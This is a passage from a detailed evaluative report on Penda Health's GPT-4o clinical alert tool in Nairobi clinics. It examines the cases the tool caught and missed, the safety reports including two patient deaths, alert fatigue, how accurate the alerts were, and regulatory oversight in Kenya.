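| Undiagnosed defects among them | 20 | 40 | 50 |
| Defects found by stethoscope | 16 | 32 | 40 |
| Babies checked per defect found | 156 | 209 | 250 |
| Referrals per defect if only babies with a murmur go to a specialist | 17 | 22 | 26 |
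| Referrals per defect if every checked baby goes to a specialist | 125 | 168 | 200 |

With the higher limit, clinicians would check about 156 babies for each defect they found. Listening to a baby's heart takes about a minute and needs only a stethoscope, which every clinic has. Finding one defect would therefore take two to three hours of clinicians' time, spread over many visits. Few people would object to that if it led to timely treatment of even one serious defect.

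The same alert would be a poor reason for a referral. Sending every flagged baby to a specialist would mean 125 appointments, and probably 125 heart scans, for each defect. Families would lose working days and spend money on transport, and many would also pay for the scan, since patients paid cash for about 44% of the visits in the rollout study. Children who needed a specialist would wait longer. Using the stethoscope first reduces the number of referrals to 17 per defect, most of them for harmless murmurs. The advice in the boy's alert was sensible even though a raised pulse proves so little, because it recommended the cheapest test from which Njeri could learn more.

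Njeri might not mind one quick check after a yellow bell about a pulse, but a clinician who opens 50 of them and hears 50 normal hearts may not open the next. Emergency departments have had this problem with sepsis alerts. In one American study that Sepanski and colleagues cite, almost 17% of children with a high or low temperature met the criteria for an alert, and only 2.5% of those flagged had severe sepsis or septic shock. Sepanski's team blames such rates for alert fatigue, in which staff see so many false alarms that they become reluctant to use the tool.

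The last column of the table is a reason not to give the pulse too much credit. Listening to every feverish baby's heart would find 40 of the 50 defects, while an alert set at a pulse of 177 would find 16. The alert would take fewer checks per defect found, 156 instead of 250, but it would miss most of the affected babies. If heart defects did not raise the pulse at all, the alert would find only ten defects and take 250 checks for each, the same as listening to every feverish baby, so its only value would be as a reminder to listen.

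Reminders have some value in a clinic that sees five or six patients an hour, since clinicians forget simple rules. But Penda could build the reminder without asking GPT-4o to judge the pulse. It could add a line to the prompt for clinical notes that calls for a yellow alert when a feverish infant's notes include no heart examination. That would find more defects than waiting for a fast pulse, but it would also produce more alerts and perhaps more stock phrases about normal heart sounds.

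The example also gives a rough estimate of how often to expect a case like the boy's. Korom and colleagues put Penda's patient visits at about 400,000 a year. In the randomized trial, Agweyu and colleagues found that 5.3% of patients were under a year old, which would mean about 21,000 infant visits a year. If about half of those infants had a fever, Penda would see around 10,000 such visits, the number in the example. With the higher limit and full cooperation from clinicians, that would mean finding 16 defects a year. The real number is probably much lower, because many of the infants are older than four months, some come more than once, and clinicians leave some alerts unopened.

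So one such catch in a year at Penda would not be surprising, and there may have been others that no reporter heard about. One catch is also consistent with many missed defects, since even in the generous version of the example, the alert at 177 leaves 34 of the 50 undiscovered. A trial the size of Penda's could not show which of these possibilities is true. Its AI Consult group included 260 infants under one, and at the example's rates fewer than one catch would be expected among them. Its 14 days of follow-up would also show little of the benefit of finding a heart defect early.

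## Other problems the tool caught: anaemia, unneeded drugs and missing tests

For six other cases, Korom and colleagues published the clinician's original notes, one reply from the tool, and the record afterwards. Three replies were red, two were yellow and one was green. The clinician changed something after each of the five red or yellow warnings.

The authors chose these six visits to illustrate the tool, which sent clinicians more than 150,000 replies during the rollout. None of the six includes a mistaken alert or one the clinician dismissed, so ordinary alerts are probably less impressive. In the report that Michigan Public carried, Njeri said she finds the recommendations helpful about half the time, and that the rest are less helpful but seldom wrong.

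The published records also end with the clinician's edits, so they don't show how the patients did later. They include only one reply per visit, though most visits produced several. If a reply leaves out a problem, the tool may have raised it at another check.

### Anaemia in a child who was vomiting

A mother brought in a child of two and a half who had vomited four times but had no fever, cough or diarrhoea. The clinician noted that the child was not pale and ordered a blood count and a strep test. Haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, was 9.9 grams per decilitre. The usual cut-off for anaemia at this age is 11, and people normally have slightly more haemoglobin at Nairobi's altitude than at sea level. The red cells were also very small, with an average volume of 58 femtolitres; anything under about 75 is small for the age. The strep test was negative. The clinician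 diagnosed only acute bacterial tonsillitis.

GPT-4o returned a red alert about the anaemia, with advice to reconsider the diagnosis, look for a cause such as iron deficiency or chronic disease, and consider ordering iron tests or asking about the child's diet. The clinician kept the tonsillitis diagnosis and added iron deficiency anaemia and unspecified vomiting.

This looks like a useful catch. Iron deficiency is common in toddlers, can slow their development and is cheap to treat. A clinician who orders a blood count to look for infection may check only the white cells, and this child did not look pale.

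However, the published results do not show that the child lacked iron. The alert gave iron deficiency as one possible cause, and the final record contains no iron tests. The child also had a high red cell count for someone with anaemia, 5.26 million per microlitre. A high count of very small red cells can be a sign of thalassaemia trait, an inherited and usually harmless condition that is common in parts of Kenya. To tell the two conditions apart, doctors sometimes divide the cell volume by the red cell count. A result above 13 suggests iron deficiency and one below 13 suggests thalassaemia trait. This child's result is about 11. But the rule is often wrong in young children, and iron deficiency is more common, so many clinicians would give iron and repeat the blood count after about a month.

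The published record doesn't show whether this clinician treated the anaemia. Korom and colleagues write in their caption that the clinician added the diagnosis "so it can be appropriately treated", but the record has no prescription for iron and no plan for another blood test.

The tonsillitis is more doubtful than the anaemia. Besides the negative test, the child had no fever and no pus on the tonsils, and the notes describe the throat as inflamed and then as having no inflammation. Rapid strep tests miss some infections, but strep throat is uncommon before the age of three. A virus is more likely, and the child may not have had a throat infection at all. The published reply mentioned none of this. The anaemia alone was enough to make the reply red, but the same reply could have covered the tonsillitis too, since both problems were with the diagnosis.

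The child is also the only patient whose case OpenAI describes in its article on the study. The article lists a fourth final diagnosis, "Group A Strep pharyngitis score <2", which is missing from the paper's table. The score counts signs of strep throat, such as fever and pus. Below 2, strep is unlikely and antibiotics are usually unnecessary. So the clinician seems to have recorded bacterial tonsillitis even though the score made strep, its most common bacterial cause, unlikely.

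The 16-year-old with the green reply had a positive strep test and a score of 3 to 4. The younger child had neither, but the published reply contained no objection to the diagnosis of a bacterial throat infection.

This could have led to an unnecessary antibiotic. If the clinician prescribed one for the tonsillitis, the treatment check would have compared the drug with a diagnosis that appeared to justify it. The published record stops before treatment, so we don't know whether the child was given one.

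### Two prescriptions withdrawn

Park (2025) gives over-prescribed antibiotics as an example of what the tool flags in *AI Helps Prevent Medical Errors in Real-World Clinics*, a report for TIME. The report describes no individual patient. One of the published red alerts was about over-prescribed antibiotics.

A 17-month-old had vomited the day before and passed several watery stools since the morning. There was no fever, blood or dehydration, and the child was still breastfeeding well. The laboratory found mucus in the stool but no parasites. The clinician diagnosed gastroenteritis and prescribed oral rehydration salts, zinc and metronidazole, a drug that kills certain parasites and bacteria.

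GPT-4o flagged the metronidazole as unnecessary because nobody had found a parasite. It recommended stopping the drug, continuing the fluids and zinc, and teaching the caregiver the signs of dehydration. The clinician removed the metronidazole.

That is standard advice. Most such illnesses in toddlers are viral and pass within days, and metronidazole can cause nausea, which would not help a child who has only just stopped vomiting. The benefit to this child of skipping the drug was probably small, but every unneeded course also increases the risk that bacteria become resistant.

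The clinician also changed the fluids from one sachet of rehydration salts a day for three days to 115 ml after every loose stool. The child weighed 11.5 kg, so the new volume matches the 10 ml per kilogram in Penda's treatment prompt. The published alert did not include a volume, so the clinician either knew the rule or got it from another reply. The change in fluids may have mattered more than stopping the drug, because dehydration is the main danger of diarrhoea at this age, and under the new plan a child with more loose stools gets more fluid.

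The child's pulse was 159 beats a minute, and the published reply did not mention it. The median resting pulse for healthy children falls from about 145 at one month to 113 at two years, so a calm 17-month-old's pulse would usually be not far above 113. Textbooks commonly put the upper limit for toddlers at 140 to 150. A pulse of 159 is less unusual in the American emergency-department data, but many of those children were feverish or upset. This child's temperature was 37.1 °C, so fever does not explain the pulse. Crying or dehydration could, although the clinician had looked for dehydration and found none.

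Charts based on similar patients would be a better guide. *Deriving temperature and age appropriate heart rate centiles for children* (2009) describes such charts, which give the expected pulse at each temperature. They are based on data from 1,933 children who came to general practices and out-of-hours centres in England with suspected infections.

The obvious step was to count the pulse again once the child was calm. The final record still shows 159, with no second count. The published reply came from the treatment check, and the earlier check on vital signs may well have produced a warning about the pulse. But GPT-4o also receives the vital signs at the treatment check, and a fast pulse matters when deciding on fluids.

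The other withdrawn prescription was for a 26-year-old man with a dry cough, a blocked nose, tiredness and two days of dizziness. He had been working from 4 a.m. to midnight for two weeks. The clinician diagnosed an upper respiratory infection, in effect a cold, and prescribed five days of a tablet that combines betamethasone, a steroid, with dexchlorpheniramine, an antihistamine that causes drowsiness.

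GPT-4o returned a red rating because the tablet does little for a cold and can have side effects. It suggested rest, fluids and steam inhalation, with a non-sedating antihistamine if necessary. The clinician replaced the tablet with cetirizine, a less sedating antihistamine, and decongestant nose drops.

Stopping the tablet was clearly right, because the man was already dizzy and short of sleep, and the steroid would not have helped his cold. The cetirizine is harder to justify, since antihistamines alone do little for colds. The instructions for the doctors who graded visits in the rollout study list a similar drug for a cold as an example of merely "adequate" treatment, or 3 out of 5. The study counted only scores of 1 and 2 as errors, so a swap like this one could turn an error into an acceptable plan in the statistics, even though the patient still left with a drug he probably did not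 need.

The man's record also has no blood pressure reading, although he was dizzy and had recently had a headache. Penda's prompt lists blood pressure as an essential measurement for adults. The first check may have produced a yellow alert about this, but the final record still has no reading. The published records of the 16-year-old and of a 30-year-old woman do include one. A serious cause is unlikely at 26, but a reading would have taken about a minute.

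Patients may still take a drug that has been deleted from their record. Korom and colleagues found that 12.3% of patients whose drugs the graders considered appropriate sought care outside Penda, compared with 7.9% of those who had received inappropriate drugs. They thought of this comparison only after the study, and they interpret the result as a sign that patients judge their care partly by whether they get the medicines they feel they need. The toddler's mother could have bought metronidazole at a pharmacy, and Penda's record would not show it.

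### A missing question and a missing test

The yellow alerts were about information the clinician did not yet have. In one visit, a ten-month-old had mouth sores and loose stools. The clinician had found oral thrush (a yeast infection) but no dehydration. GPT-4o rated the notes generally sufficient but flagged that they lacked the frequency and quantity of the stools, which would help assess the risk of dehydration. The clinician added that the child passed a small stool, loose but not watery, every four to six hours.

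That is a good question to ask about a baby with diarrhoea. The answer was reassuring, because small stools a few times a day are unlikely to dehydrate a child who is drinking well. But the published record doesn't go beyond the notes, so we can't tell whether the answer changed the treatment. The clinician may also have already known the answer and not typed it, in which case the alert improved only the notes.

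The published reply missed a contradiction in the same notes. The clinician had written that the child had had loose stools for three days, and also that they had started the day before. Penda's prompt instructs GPT-4o to look for contradictions, but to use red only for major ones. One day of diarrhoea is different enough from three that the clinician should have asked the mother again, but both statements are still in the final notes.

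The second yellow alert was for a 30-year-old woman with three days of vaginal itching and odourless white discharge. She had no pain when urinating, but the clinician had ordered only a urine test. GPT-4o accepted the urine test as a common first step but suggested a vaginal swab as more relevant. It recommended examining the sample under a microscope and growing any organisms in it, to look for yeast or bacterial vaginosis, an overgrowth of certain bacteria. The clinician added a swab with a Gram stain, which colours bacteria so they can be seen under a microscope.

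The swab suited her symptoms better than the urine test, but she may not have needed it. Itching with a white, odourless discharge is typical of a yeast infection, which clinicians often treat without a test, especially where tests are expensive for patients. A swab is more useful when symptoms are unclear or keep coming back. The published record doesn't include the result or the treatment, so the swab may have changed her treatment, confirmed what the clinician already suspected, or only added to her bill.

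A tool that flags missing tests will predictably lead to more testing. The graders found unjustified tests in 15.8% of visits with AI Consult and 13.9% of visits without it. That difference could easily be due to chance, but it is a reason not to count every added test as an improvement.

### How the catches differ

The record already contained a blood result showing anaemia, which the clinician had not acted on. In the two drug cases, the clinician had prescribed a drug without a good reason. In the yellow cases, the clinician had left out a useful question or test. The infant with the heart defect fits two of these descriptions, because his fast pulse was in the record and the heart examination was missing.

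The table compares each kind of catch with Penda's instructions and the results for a larger sample of visits. The percentages are the shares of March and April 2025 visits in which the graders found the corresponding error.

| Kind of catch | Published example | Penda's instruction | Error without the tool | Error with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding with no matching diagnosis | Anaemia | Names anaemia and requires red | 26.7% | 27.0% |
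| Drug without a good reason | Metronidazole; steroid-antihistamine tablet | General rule against unnecessary drugs | 59.4% | 52.3% |
| Missing question | Frequency of stools | General rule on incomplete notes | 69.1% | 58.9% |
| Missing test | Vaginal swab | General rule on missing tests | 36.5% | 32.9% |

Penda requires a red alert when anaemia is missing from the list of diagnoses, so the model did not have to rate how much the omission mattered. It only had to identify a haemoglobin of 9.9 as low for the child's age and the red cells as small. An if-then reminder like those Penda used in 2019 could probably have caught the same omission, since it would need only the child's age, the haemoglobin result and the diagnoses.

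The other four catches depended more on what GPT-4o had learned in training. Penda's treatment prompt mentions antibiotics for confirmed viral illnesses, but not metronidazole for diarrhoea. It mentions sedating antihistamines only as a danger to young children, but the model reasonably raised a similar objection for a 26-year-old man. The prompts don't mention counting stools or taking vaginal swabs. To notice that the stool frequency was missing, the software had to read a paragraph of hurried free text and work out what else a clinician would need to know. Penda's earlier reminders would have needed a separate rule for each of these cases.

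Graders found that inappropriate drugs, missing history and missing tests were less common with the tool, but missed additional diagnoses were not. This is a little surprising because the anaemia case, which OpenAI chose as its example, involved that kind of error. One possible reason is that clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, which gave the graders more findings to compare with the diagnoses. The category also covers much more than anaemia, so the tool could be good at catching anaemia but poor at catching other conditions.

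Penda's rule on unlisted anaemia also covers malnutrition in children. In the randomized trial, Agweyu and colleagues found that clinicians with the tool diagnosed malnutrition in 38% of eligible children under five, and those without it in 36%, which is no clear difference. So a strict instruction in the prompt does not seem to be enough to get a diagnosis into the record.

The evidence on drugs is mixed too. One clinician said in Penda's survey that the tool made them "thoughtful on prescriptions of medication that we unnecessarily administer", which fits the fall in inappropriate drugs in the rollout study. But Agweyu and colleagues found no clear difference in correct antibiotic use among feverish patients, although spending on antibiotics was about 15 US cents lower per patient with the tool. The toddler on metronidazole had no fever, so a catch like that could have affected spending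 but not the measure of correct use.

An alert's colour was also a poor guide to how serious the problem was. The alert about the infant's heart was only yellow, while none of the three published red alerts concerned an emergency. The cold and the diarrhoea would probably have cleared up with or without the unneeded drugs.

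## Cases where an alert was hidden, went unheeded or never came

Two of the patients in Penda's patient safety reports from the 2025 rollout died after GPT-4o had returned several red alerts about each of them. One patient's clinician had no way of seeing the alerts, and nobody knows whether the other patient's clinician saw them.

### Twelve reports

Since 2020, any Penda employee has been able to file a patient safety report. The customer service team often files one when a patient suffers harm that might be connected with a visit. Staff also report unavoidable harm, such as a first allergic reaction to a drug, and serious errors that hurt no one.

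Penda's clinical quality team reviews every report. For the rollout, Korom and colleagues also wanted to know how severe each event was, whether care had lapsed, and what part AI Consult had played. If the clinician did not have the tool, reviewers looked up the alerts stored in shadow mode and judged whether those alerts could have prevented the harm. If the clinician did have it, they considered whether an alert had caused the harm, the tool had failed to prevent it, or the clinician had missed a useful alert or not acted on it.

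Staff filed five reports about the roughly 19,000 visits without the tool and seven about the roughly 20,600 visits with it. These numbers are too small to show which group was safer. Korom and colleagues describe most of the cases in only a few words, without the clinician's notes or the wording of the alerts, so we know much less about them than about the six catches they published in full.

### Alerts that only the software stored

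In three of the five visits without the tool, shadow mode had stored red alerts that might have prevented the lapse if the clinician had seen and followed them. In one, the clinician did not investigate a patient's anaemia. In another, a newborn received an unsafe prescription, though Korom and colleagues do not name the drug. The third patient, a young adult with chest pain and a fast pulse, later died. GPT-4o had returned several red alerts recommending a closer examination of the heart and lungs.

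The chest pain alerts closely match one of Penda's examples of a red alert. Most chest pain in young adults has a minor cause, such as a strained muscle, but a fast pulse raises concern about a clot in the lungs or an inflamed heart. A heart tracing and an oxygen reading would have been reasonable first steps. Korom and colleagues don't give the cause of death or say how long after the visit the patient died.

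A computer had stored a warning about this patient and nobody was looking at it, which is uncomfortable. Penda's clinical leaders could view the model's replies, but there were more than 8,000 a day, and almost half of the comparison group's visits had a red alert at the first check in at least one category. No one could have phoned a clinician about each red alert. The study had a comparison group because no one yet knew whether the alerts did any good. The patient received the care Penda would have given without the study.

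Still, Penda could have chosen a much smaller set of alerts in advance, such as repeated red alerts about chest pain or low oxygen, and sent them to a senior clinician even when the visit was in the comparison group. That would have slightly weakened the comparison. Korom and colleagues mention no such arrangement. Their safety monitoring relied on patient safety reports, which staff file after something has gone wrong.

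### The infant with low oxygen

Three of the seven reports from visits with the tool concern useful red or yellow alerts that the clinician did not see or did not follow. Korom and colleagues describe only one of these visits. The patient, an infant with vomiting, fever and low blood oxygen, died. AI Consult had produced several red alerts with advice to reassess the child's breathing and give oxygen.

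Clinicians have to acknowledge red alerts, but there is no record of whether this one did, because the visit took place early in the rollout's first month, before Penda began tracking acknowledgements. Red alerts were also not reliably visible then. Penda's log recorded that GPT-4o had replied, but not whether anything had appeared on the clinician's screen.

The pop-up may never have appeared, or it may have appeared too late, since replies were often slow that month. The clinician may also have seen it and clicked past it. During the same weeks, clinicians with the tool left nearly as many visits in red as colleagues who could not see the alerts. That makes it more plausible that the alerts often went unseen, but the figures would have been the same if clinicians had seen the alerts and ignored them.

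In their discussion, Korom and colleagues write that clinicians with the tool "ignored critical alerts in some cases". That may be true of the other two visits, but their account of the infant's visit does not support it, and assuming it would be unfair to the clinician.

Somebody had measured the infant's oxygen and entered the result in the record. Clinical officers learn in training that low oxygen in a feverish infant is a danger sign, and it normally calls for oxygen and an urgent transfer to hospital. So the alerts would have repeated a warning already in the notes. This failure differs from those in the anaemia and newborn prescription cases, where the clinician may not have known there was a problem.

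### Visits in which the tool had nothing useful to offer

In three more visits where the clinician had AI Consult, it did not suggest anything safer than what the clinician was doing. The first involved a misdiagnosis related to a peptic ulcer, a sore in the lining of the stomach or upper gut, in a child. It is unclear from the report whether the clinician missed an ulcer or diagnosed one that wasn't there. In the second, a woman in the first three months of pregnancy received a drug that is unsafe at that stage. In the third, the clinician missed a positive test for *H. pylori*, a stomach bacterium that can cause ulcers.

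The pregnancy case is the most surprising of the three, because software has been matching drugs against patients' conditions for decades. A fixed list of drugs to avoid in pregnancy would probably have caught the problem if the pregnancy was in the record. Reviewers classed the visit as a failure of the tool rather than a case of missing information, which suggests the pregnancy was recorded. In Penda's survey, one clinician asked for the tool to have up-to-date guidelines for pregnant patients.

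The missed *H. pylori* result resembles the anaemia that GPT-4o caught in the vomiting child, because in both cases a laboratory result called for a diagnosis that the clinician had not made. Penda lists anaemia in its instructions as a reason for a red alert, and the model may be less dependable with results that Penda does not list. The *H. pylori* result may also have arrived after the last check, in which case GPT-4o never received it.

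In the last three reports, two from visits without AI Consult and one from a visit with it, necessary information was missing because no one had typed it into the record or the patient had left before the clinician could finish. Korom and colleagues conclude that AI Consult could not have changed the outcome of these visits.

That is clearly right about a patient who walks out. It is less convincing about incomplete notes, since one of the tool's main jobs is to point out missing history, as it did for the ten-month-old with loose stools. If the notes in these visits had an obvious gap, either the tool failed to flag it or the clinician left it open after being alerted. The descriptions are too short to show which happened.

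### Where the chain can break

An alert can help a patient only if five steps go right in order. The table sorts the 12 reports by the step that failed.

| Step | What has to happen | Reports in which it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | Someone types the relevant fact into the record | Three visits with missing information |
| Recognition | GPT-4o identifies the problem and rates it as serious | The child's ulcer diagnosis, the drug in early pregnancy, the *H. pylori* test |
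| Display | The alert reaches the clinician while the patient is still there | The anaemia, the newborn's prescription and the chest pain, all hidden by design; possibly the infant |
| Attention | The clinician reads and understands the alert | Possibly the infant and two other visits with the tool |
| Action | The clinician changes the plan and the patient gets the care | Possibly the same three visits |

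A tool that usually works at each step can still fail often. If each of five steps worked nine times in ten, independently of the others, an alert would help only 59% of the patients who needed it. In practice the steps are not independent. A rushed clinician is likely to write sparse notes and also to click past the pop-up, so the failures will tend to affect the same patients.

Recognition failed in three of these 12 visits. Most public discussion of medical AI is about this step, which a newer model would improve. A better model might also have requested some of the missing details, but it would not have helped a clinician whose screen stayed blank. Penda fixed part of the display problem during the first month by rewriting the code, and giving every clinician the tool would remove the part caused by the study's design. A broken internet connection would still stop alerts from arriving,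 a problem that clinicians reported to Obong'o and colleagues about version 1.

It is harder to verify that a clinician paid attention to an alert than that the software displayed it. Tracking acknowledgements shows only that a clinician clicked a button, and people click buttons just to close pop-ups. Penda could ask clinicians to type a reason when they override a red alert about a danger sign, which would leave a better record. But if the software required a reason for every red alert, clinicians would soon be typing stock answers such as "noted" dozens of times a day.

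Even a clinician who reads the alert and agrees with it may not be able to act on it. The infant needed oxygen, then probably transport to a hospital and a bed there, none of which AI Consult can supply. A family may also refuse a referral because of the cost.

### Were the deaths preventable?

Korom and colleagues write that reviewers judged both deaths "potentially preventable with correct AI Consult use". That phrase doesn't fit either patient well, because the young adult's clinician did not have AI Consult, and the infant's clinician may have had a version that was not showing its alerts.

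The word "potentially" also covers the assumptions that the clinician would have believed the alert and acted on it quickly, that treatment would have been available, and that it could still have stopped the illness. Whether treatment could still have helped the young adult depends heavily on the cause of death, so an outsider can't judge the claim without knowing it. Doctors can often treat a clot in the lungs if they find it in time, but some other causes of sudden death in young people are much harder to treat.

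Hindsight makes an alert look better than it was. A reviewer who knows that a patient with chest pain died will naturally read "evaluate the heart and lungs" as a correct prediction, but the same advice may have appeared for dozens of other patients with chest pain who recovered. Reviewers found relevant red alerts in three of the five reported visits. We would expect two or three of any five visits picked at random to have a red alert, since 45% to 50% of the comparison group's visits began with at least one.

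This comparison is a little unfair to the tool. The reviewers judged whether the advice addressed what went wrong, rather than just counting red alerts, and repeated alerts about the heart and lungs are specific. A fairer test, which Penda has the data to run, would be to take the stored visits of all young adults with chest pain and a fast pulse, remove the outcomes, and count how many had the same alerts. The alerts deserve much more credit if only a few of these patients had them than if nearly all did.

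Korom and colleagues write that each event was "independently reviewed", but the only reviewers they identify are Penda's own clinical quality team, who wrote the specifications for AI Consult and tested it before the launch. The team knows the clinics and the software better than anyone else, which is useful in such a review. But they also had reasons to hope that the tool could have saved patients and had harmed none, which are the two main conclusions they reached. Having a couple of outside doctors read the 12 records would have taken little time or money.

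The infant's death was probably preventable, since low oxygen can be measured and often treated. The advice to give oxygen was correct however the facts are interpreted. But it is uncertain whether AI Consult would have prevented the death, because the clinician already had the oxygen reading.

### Harm that nobody reports

Korom and colleagues found no report in which AI Consult's advice had created a new risk. How reassuring this is depends on how many such cases would have reached the quality team. The randomized trial gives some idea of that number.

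In the trial, research assistants from outside Penda phoned patients three and 14 days after the visit. Agweyu and colleagues recorded 27 hospital admissions and six deaths as serious adverse events among 9,691 patients, or about one death per 1,600 patients. At that rate, about 25 of the rollout's patients would have died within two weeks of their visit, but Penda's staff filed reports on two deaths.

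Penda probably did not hear about some of the deaths during the rollout, and nobody has checked the alerts from those patients' visits. Its routine follow-up call, eight days after a visit, reached fewer than 40% of the rollout's patients, and a family whose child died in a hospital across the city might never have told the clinic. The gap also has innocent explanations. Some of the deaths would have had nothing to do with the visit, so staff would have had no reason to file a report. The rate was also calculated from only six deaths, so the true figure for the rollout could have been ten, or 50.

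Harm from a false "all clear" is especially hard to find this way. Suppose a clinician has a slight doubt about a patient, sees a green tick and sends the patient home. If the patient gets worse and goes elsewhere, nobody at Penda learns of it. If the patient comes back, the notes contain a plausible diagnosis that got a green tick, and nothing marks the first visit as a failure of the tool.

Even when such a case reaches the quality team, the reviewers may count it as harmless. Korom and colleagues say AI Consult "did not change the course of the clinical encounter" in the ulcer, pregnancy and *H. pylori* visits, but they don't explain how anyone could know this. Penda designed the green tick as a signal to carry on, so a clinician who might once have asked a colleague may now not ask.

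Version 1 made errors of this kind. Agweyu and colleagues rechecked the replies that doctors had rated as major safety concerns and found that most involved omissions, such as endorsing a wrong test or treatment the clinician had already chosen. One reply, about a 28-year-old woman with pain in the lower right of her abdomen, left out a pregnancy test. Such pain can come from a pregnancy growing outside the womb, which can kill. The follow-up reviews found no patient harmed by version 1's bad advice, but they covered only the sampled visits.

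The best way to look for false reassurance is to start from the patients rather than the reports. Penda could review what the tool showed at each check for everyone who was admitted to hospital or died within two weeks, whatever the suspected cause. The trial's follow-up calls produced a list of these patients.

### Who watches for failures

Several groups outside Penda monitored the trial. A study doctor reviewed each suspected event with the lead researcher, and a panel of six Kenyan family doctors then decided whether the tool had caused it. Investigators had 48 hours from learning of a serious event to notify PATH, the ethics committees and an independent safety board. The board reviewed the data after the first 1,000 patients and could recommend changing, suspending or ending the trial.

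The panel attributed none of the 33 serious events to AI Consult. In the main analysis, 17 patients in the comparison group and 14 in the AI Consult group died or were hospitalized. The other two events presumably involved patients the researchers had excluded, for example because the wrong clinician had seen them. After adjustment, the odds of death or hospitalization were 23% lower with the tool, but the uncertainty ranged from 70% lower to 94% higher, so the trial is compatible with a large benefit or a substantial harm.

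The study also could not rule out rare harms. By a standard rule of thumb, if none of about 4,700 patients suffers a given harm, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,600. Across Penda's 400,000 visits a year, that would be about 250 patients. Agweyu and colleagues warn more generally that the lack of a difference between the groups does not prove the tool is equally safe.

The panel may also have been better at spotting bad advice than at noticing when advice was missing. Its members did not see the tool's alerts when they judged the trial's main outcome. The paper doesn't make clear which records they used to judge the serious events, but if they again worked without the alerts, they could not have noticed that a dying patient's last alert had been green.

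These arrangements ended with the trial. In routine use, the main safeguard is again Penda's own reporting system, and until recently no Kenyan regulator had claimed a role in overseeing AI Consult. The Pharmacy and Poisons Board, which regulates medical devices in Kenya, decided before the trial that the tool fell outside its scope. Ethics committees, county governments and the national research commission approved the studies, but approving a study is different from supervising a product in daily use.

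In their review of version 1, Agweyu and colleagues argued that health systems should monitor such tools after launch much as they monitor new medicines, partly because companies keep changing the models. They doubted that developers would do this unless a rule required it. The Board already collects reports of suspected drug reactions through an electronic system, described in Kenya Law's *The Pharmacy and Poisons (Pharmacovigilance and Post Market Surveillance) Rules*.

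In April 2026 the Board also moved to regulate medical software, but accounts differ on how far it has got. The Star (2026) reported that the Board had published a guideline and that makers must now prove their software is safe and accurate. Ouma (2026) called the document a draft in *Kenya tightens oversight of medical device software*. In May, Ngugi (2026) wrote in *Kenya Pushes Clinical-Level Oversight for AI Tools in Healthcare* that the Board was still drafting the rules.

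Ngugi says the rules would cover AI systems that help clinicians make medical decisions, which describes AI Consult. It is unclear whether the Board will now reverse its earlier decision. If it does, Penda would have to keep monitoring the tool in use. According to Ouma, it would also have to send the Board annual reports and track software versions. Someone outside the company could then check a record of any change from GPT-4o to another model.

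Two of the other requirements could be hard for Penda to meet. Paulyne Wairimu, who leads the Board's work on medical devices, told The Star that AI tools should be trained on data from Kenyans, and that developers must show they store data in Kenya and do not share it with third parties. Penda did not train GPT-4o and can't choose its training data. It sends every patient's notes to OpenAI after removing names and other identifiers. A strict reading of either rule might shut AI Consult down, which would protect patients from its mistakes but also mean it no longer caught problems in their care.

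Nobody could have learned from a licence whether the infant's alerts were visible. Nicholas Okumu, an orthopaedic surgeon at Kenyatta National Hospital who studies AI in healthcare and had no part in the trial, warned in NPR's report that even approved AI can cause harm, "so oversight has to stay active". For AI Consult, that would mean someone outside Penda regularly reading the records of patients who died or were hospitalised, including cases nobody reported.

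## How often the alerts are right and what clinicians do with them

The randomized trial is a better guide to how often AI Consult gives good advice than Penda's published cases, which are too few and too carefully chosen to show this. Agweyu and colleagues asked their panel of six Kenyan family doctors to review 1,000 red alerts. The doctors rated 494 definitely safe and appropriate, 424 mostly safe and appropriate, 40 neutral, 31 somewhat unsafe or inappropriate, and 11 unsafe and inappropriate.

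By that count, 92% of the red alerts contained good advice and 4% contained bad advice. But red alerts are common. Near the end of the rollout, about 35% of visits by clinicians with the tool had a red alert on the first check of at least one part of the visit. At that rate, Penda's 400,000 visits a year would produce at least 140,000 red alerts. About 5,900 of them would contain bad advice, including 1,500 in the worst category. Many of these would do no harm, because clinicians can refuse the advice and some errors, such as a poor suggestion about a cough syrup, rarely injure anyone.

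The doctors judged whether the advice was sound, not whether it justified an interruption. A reminder to add mild anaemia to the diagnoses can be safe and appropriate but hardly worth a pop-up. The review also excludes problems GPT-4o missed and yellow alerts, like the one about the infant's heart. Penda uses yellow for less certain problems, so yellow advice is probably right less often than red.

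Version 1 seems to have done worse. Agweyu and colleagues reviewed that version and found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 of 1,469 replies, or 7.8%. The reviewers had major safety concerns about 37 of these and minor concerns about 78.

Penda's rebuilding of the tool may explain some of the improvement from 7.8% to 4%, but the two reviews are hard to compare. The version 1 review covered only the longest type of reply, which gave several paragraphs on possible diagnoses, tests and treatments. That leaves more room for a bad suggestion than a single reason and action. Obong'o and colleagues found that clinicians chose this type in only 15% of requests. The two reviews also used different doctors and scales, and one reviewer raised ten of the 37 major concerns.

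### Why the panel faulted most of the clinicians' decisions

Clinicians in the trial fully followed 195 of the 1,000 red alerts, partly followed 573 and did not follow 232. The panel considered their decisions clinically justified in 284 cases and unjustified in 716.

The 71.6% reflects the panel's judgment of how clinicians responded to the alerts. A flow diagram in the trial paper sorts the alerts by the quality of the advice, then by how far the clinician followed it, and then by whether the panel thought the clinician was right to follow or disregard it. The figure doesn't show that clinicians treated seven patients in ten badly, because their care as a whole may have been better or worse than their responses to the alerts.

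Clinicians disregarded only 232 alerts entirely, so they followed at least some of the advice in at least 484 of the 716 unjustified decisions. Only 82 alerts were neutral or worse, so at least 634 of the unjustified decisions were responses to good advice. Clinicians fully followed only 195 alerts in total, so in at least 439 of the unjustified decisions, the advice was good and they followed it partly or not at all. The most likely explanation is that the panel expected clinicians to follow good advice completely and faulted many who followed only some of it.

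During the rollout, the red alert about the toddler with diarrhoea recommended stopping metronidazole, continuing fluids and zinc, and teaching the caregiver the signs of dehydration. The clinician stopped the drug and improved the instructions for fluids, but the final notes do not mention teaching the mother the signs. A strict reviewer could call that partial adherence without good reason, although the child got most of the benefit.

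Agweyu and colleagues do not define "justified", so this explanation could be wrong. It is also unclear how the panel treated clinicians who had a good reason but did not type it, for example because the pharmacy had run out of the drug or the family could not pay for the test. If the panel worked only from the notes, it may have counted every unexplained refusal as unjustified. The researchers also do not report how they chose the 1,000 alerts or how often two panel members agreed about them.

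It seems safe to conclude that clinicians left a lot of good advice unused. They used more of it than they had with version 1, when they made no change in response to the model in 62% of the reviewed visits. But the notes from many of those visits needed no correction, whereas a red alert means that GPT-4o has found something it rates as serious.

### Errors under each colour

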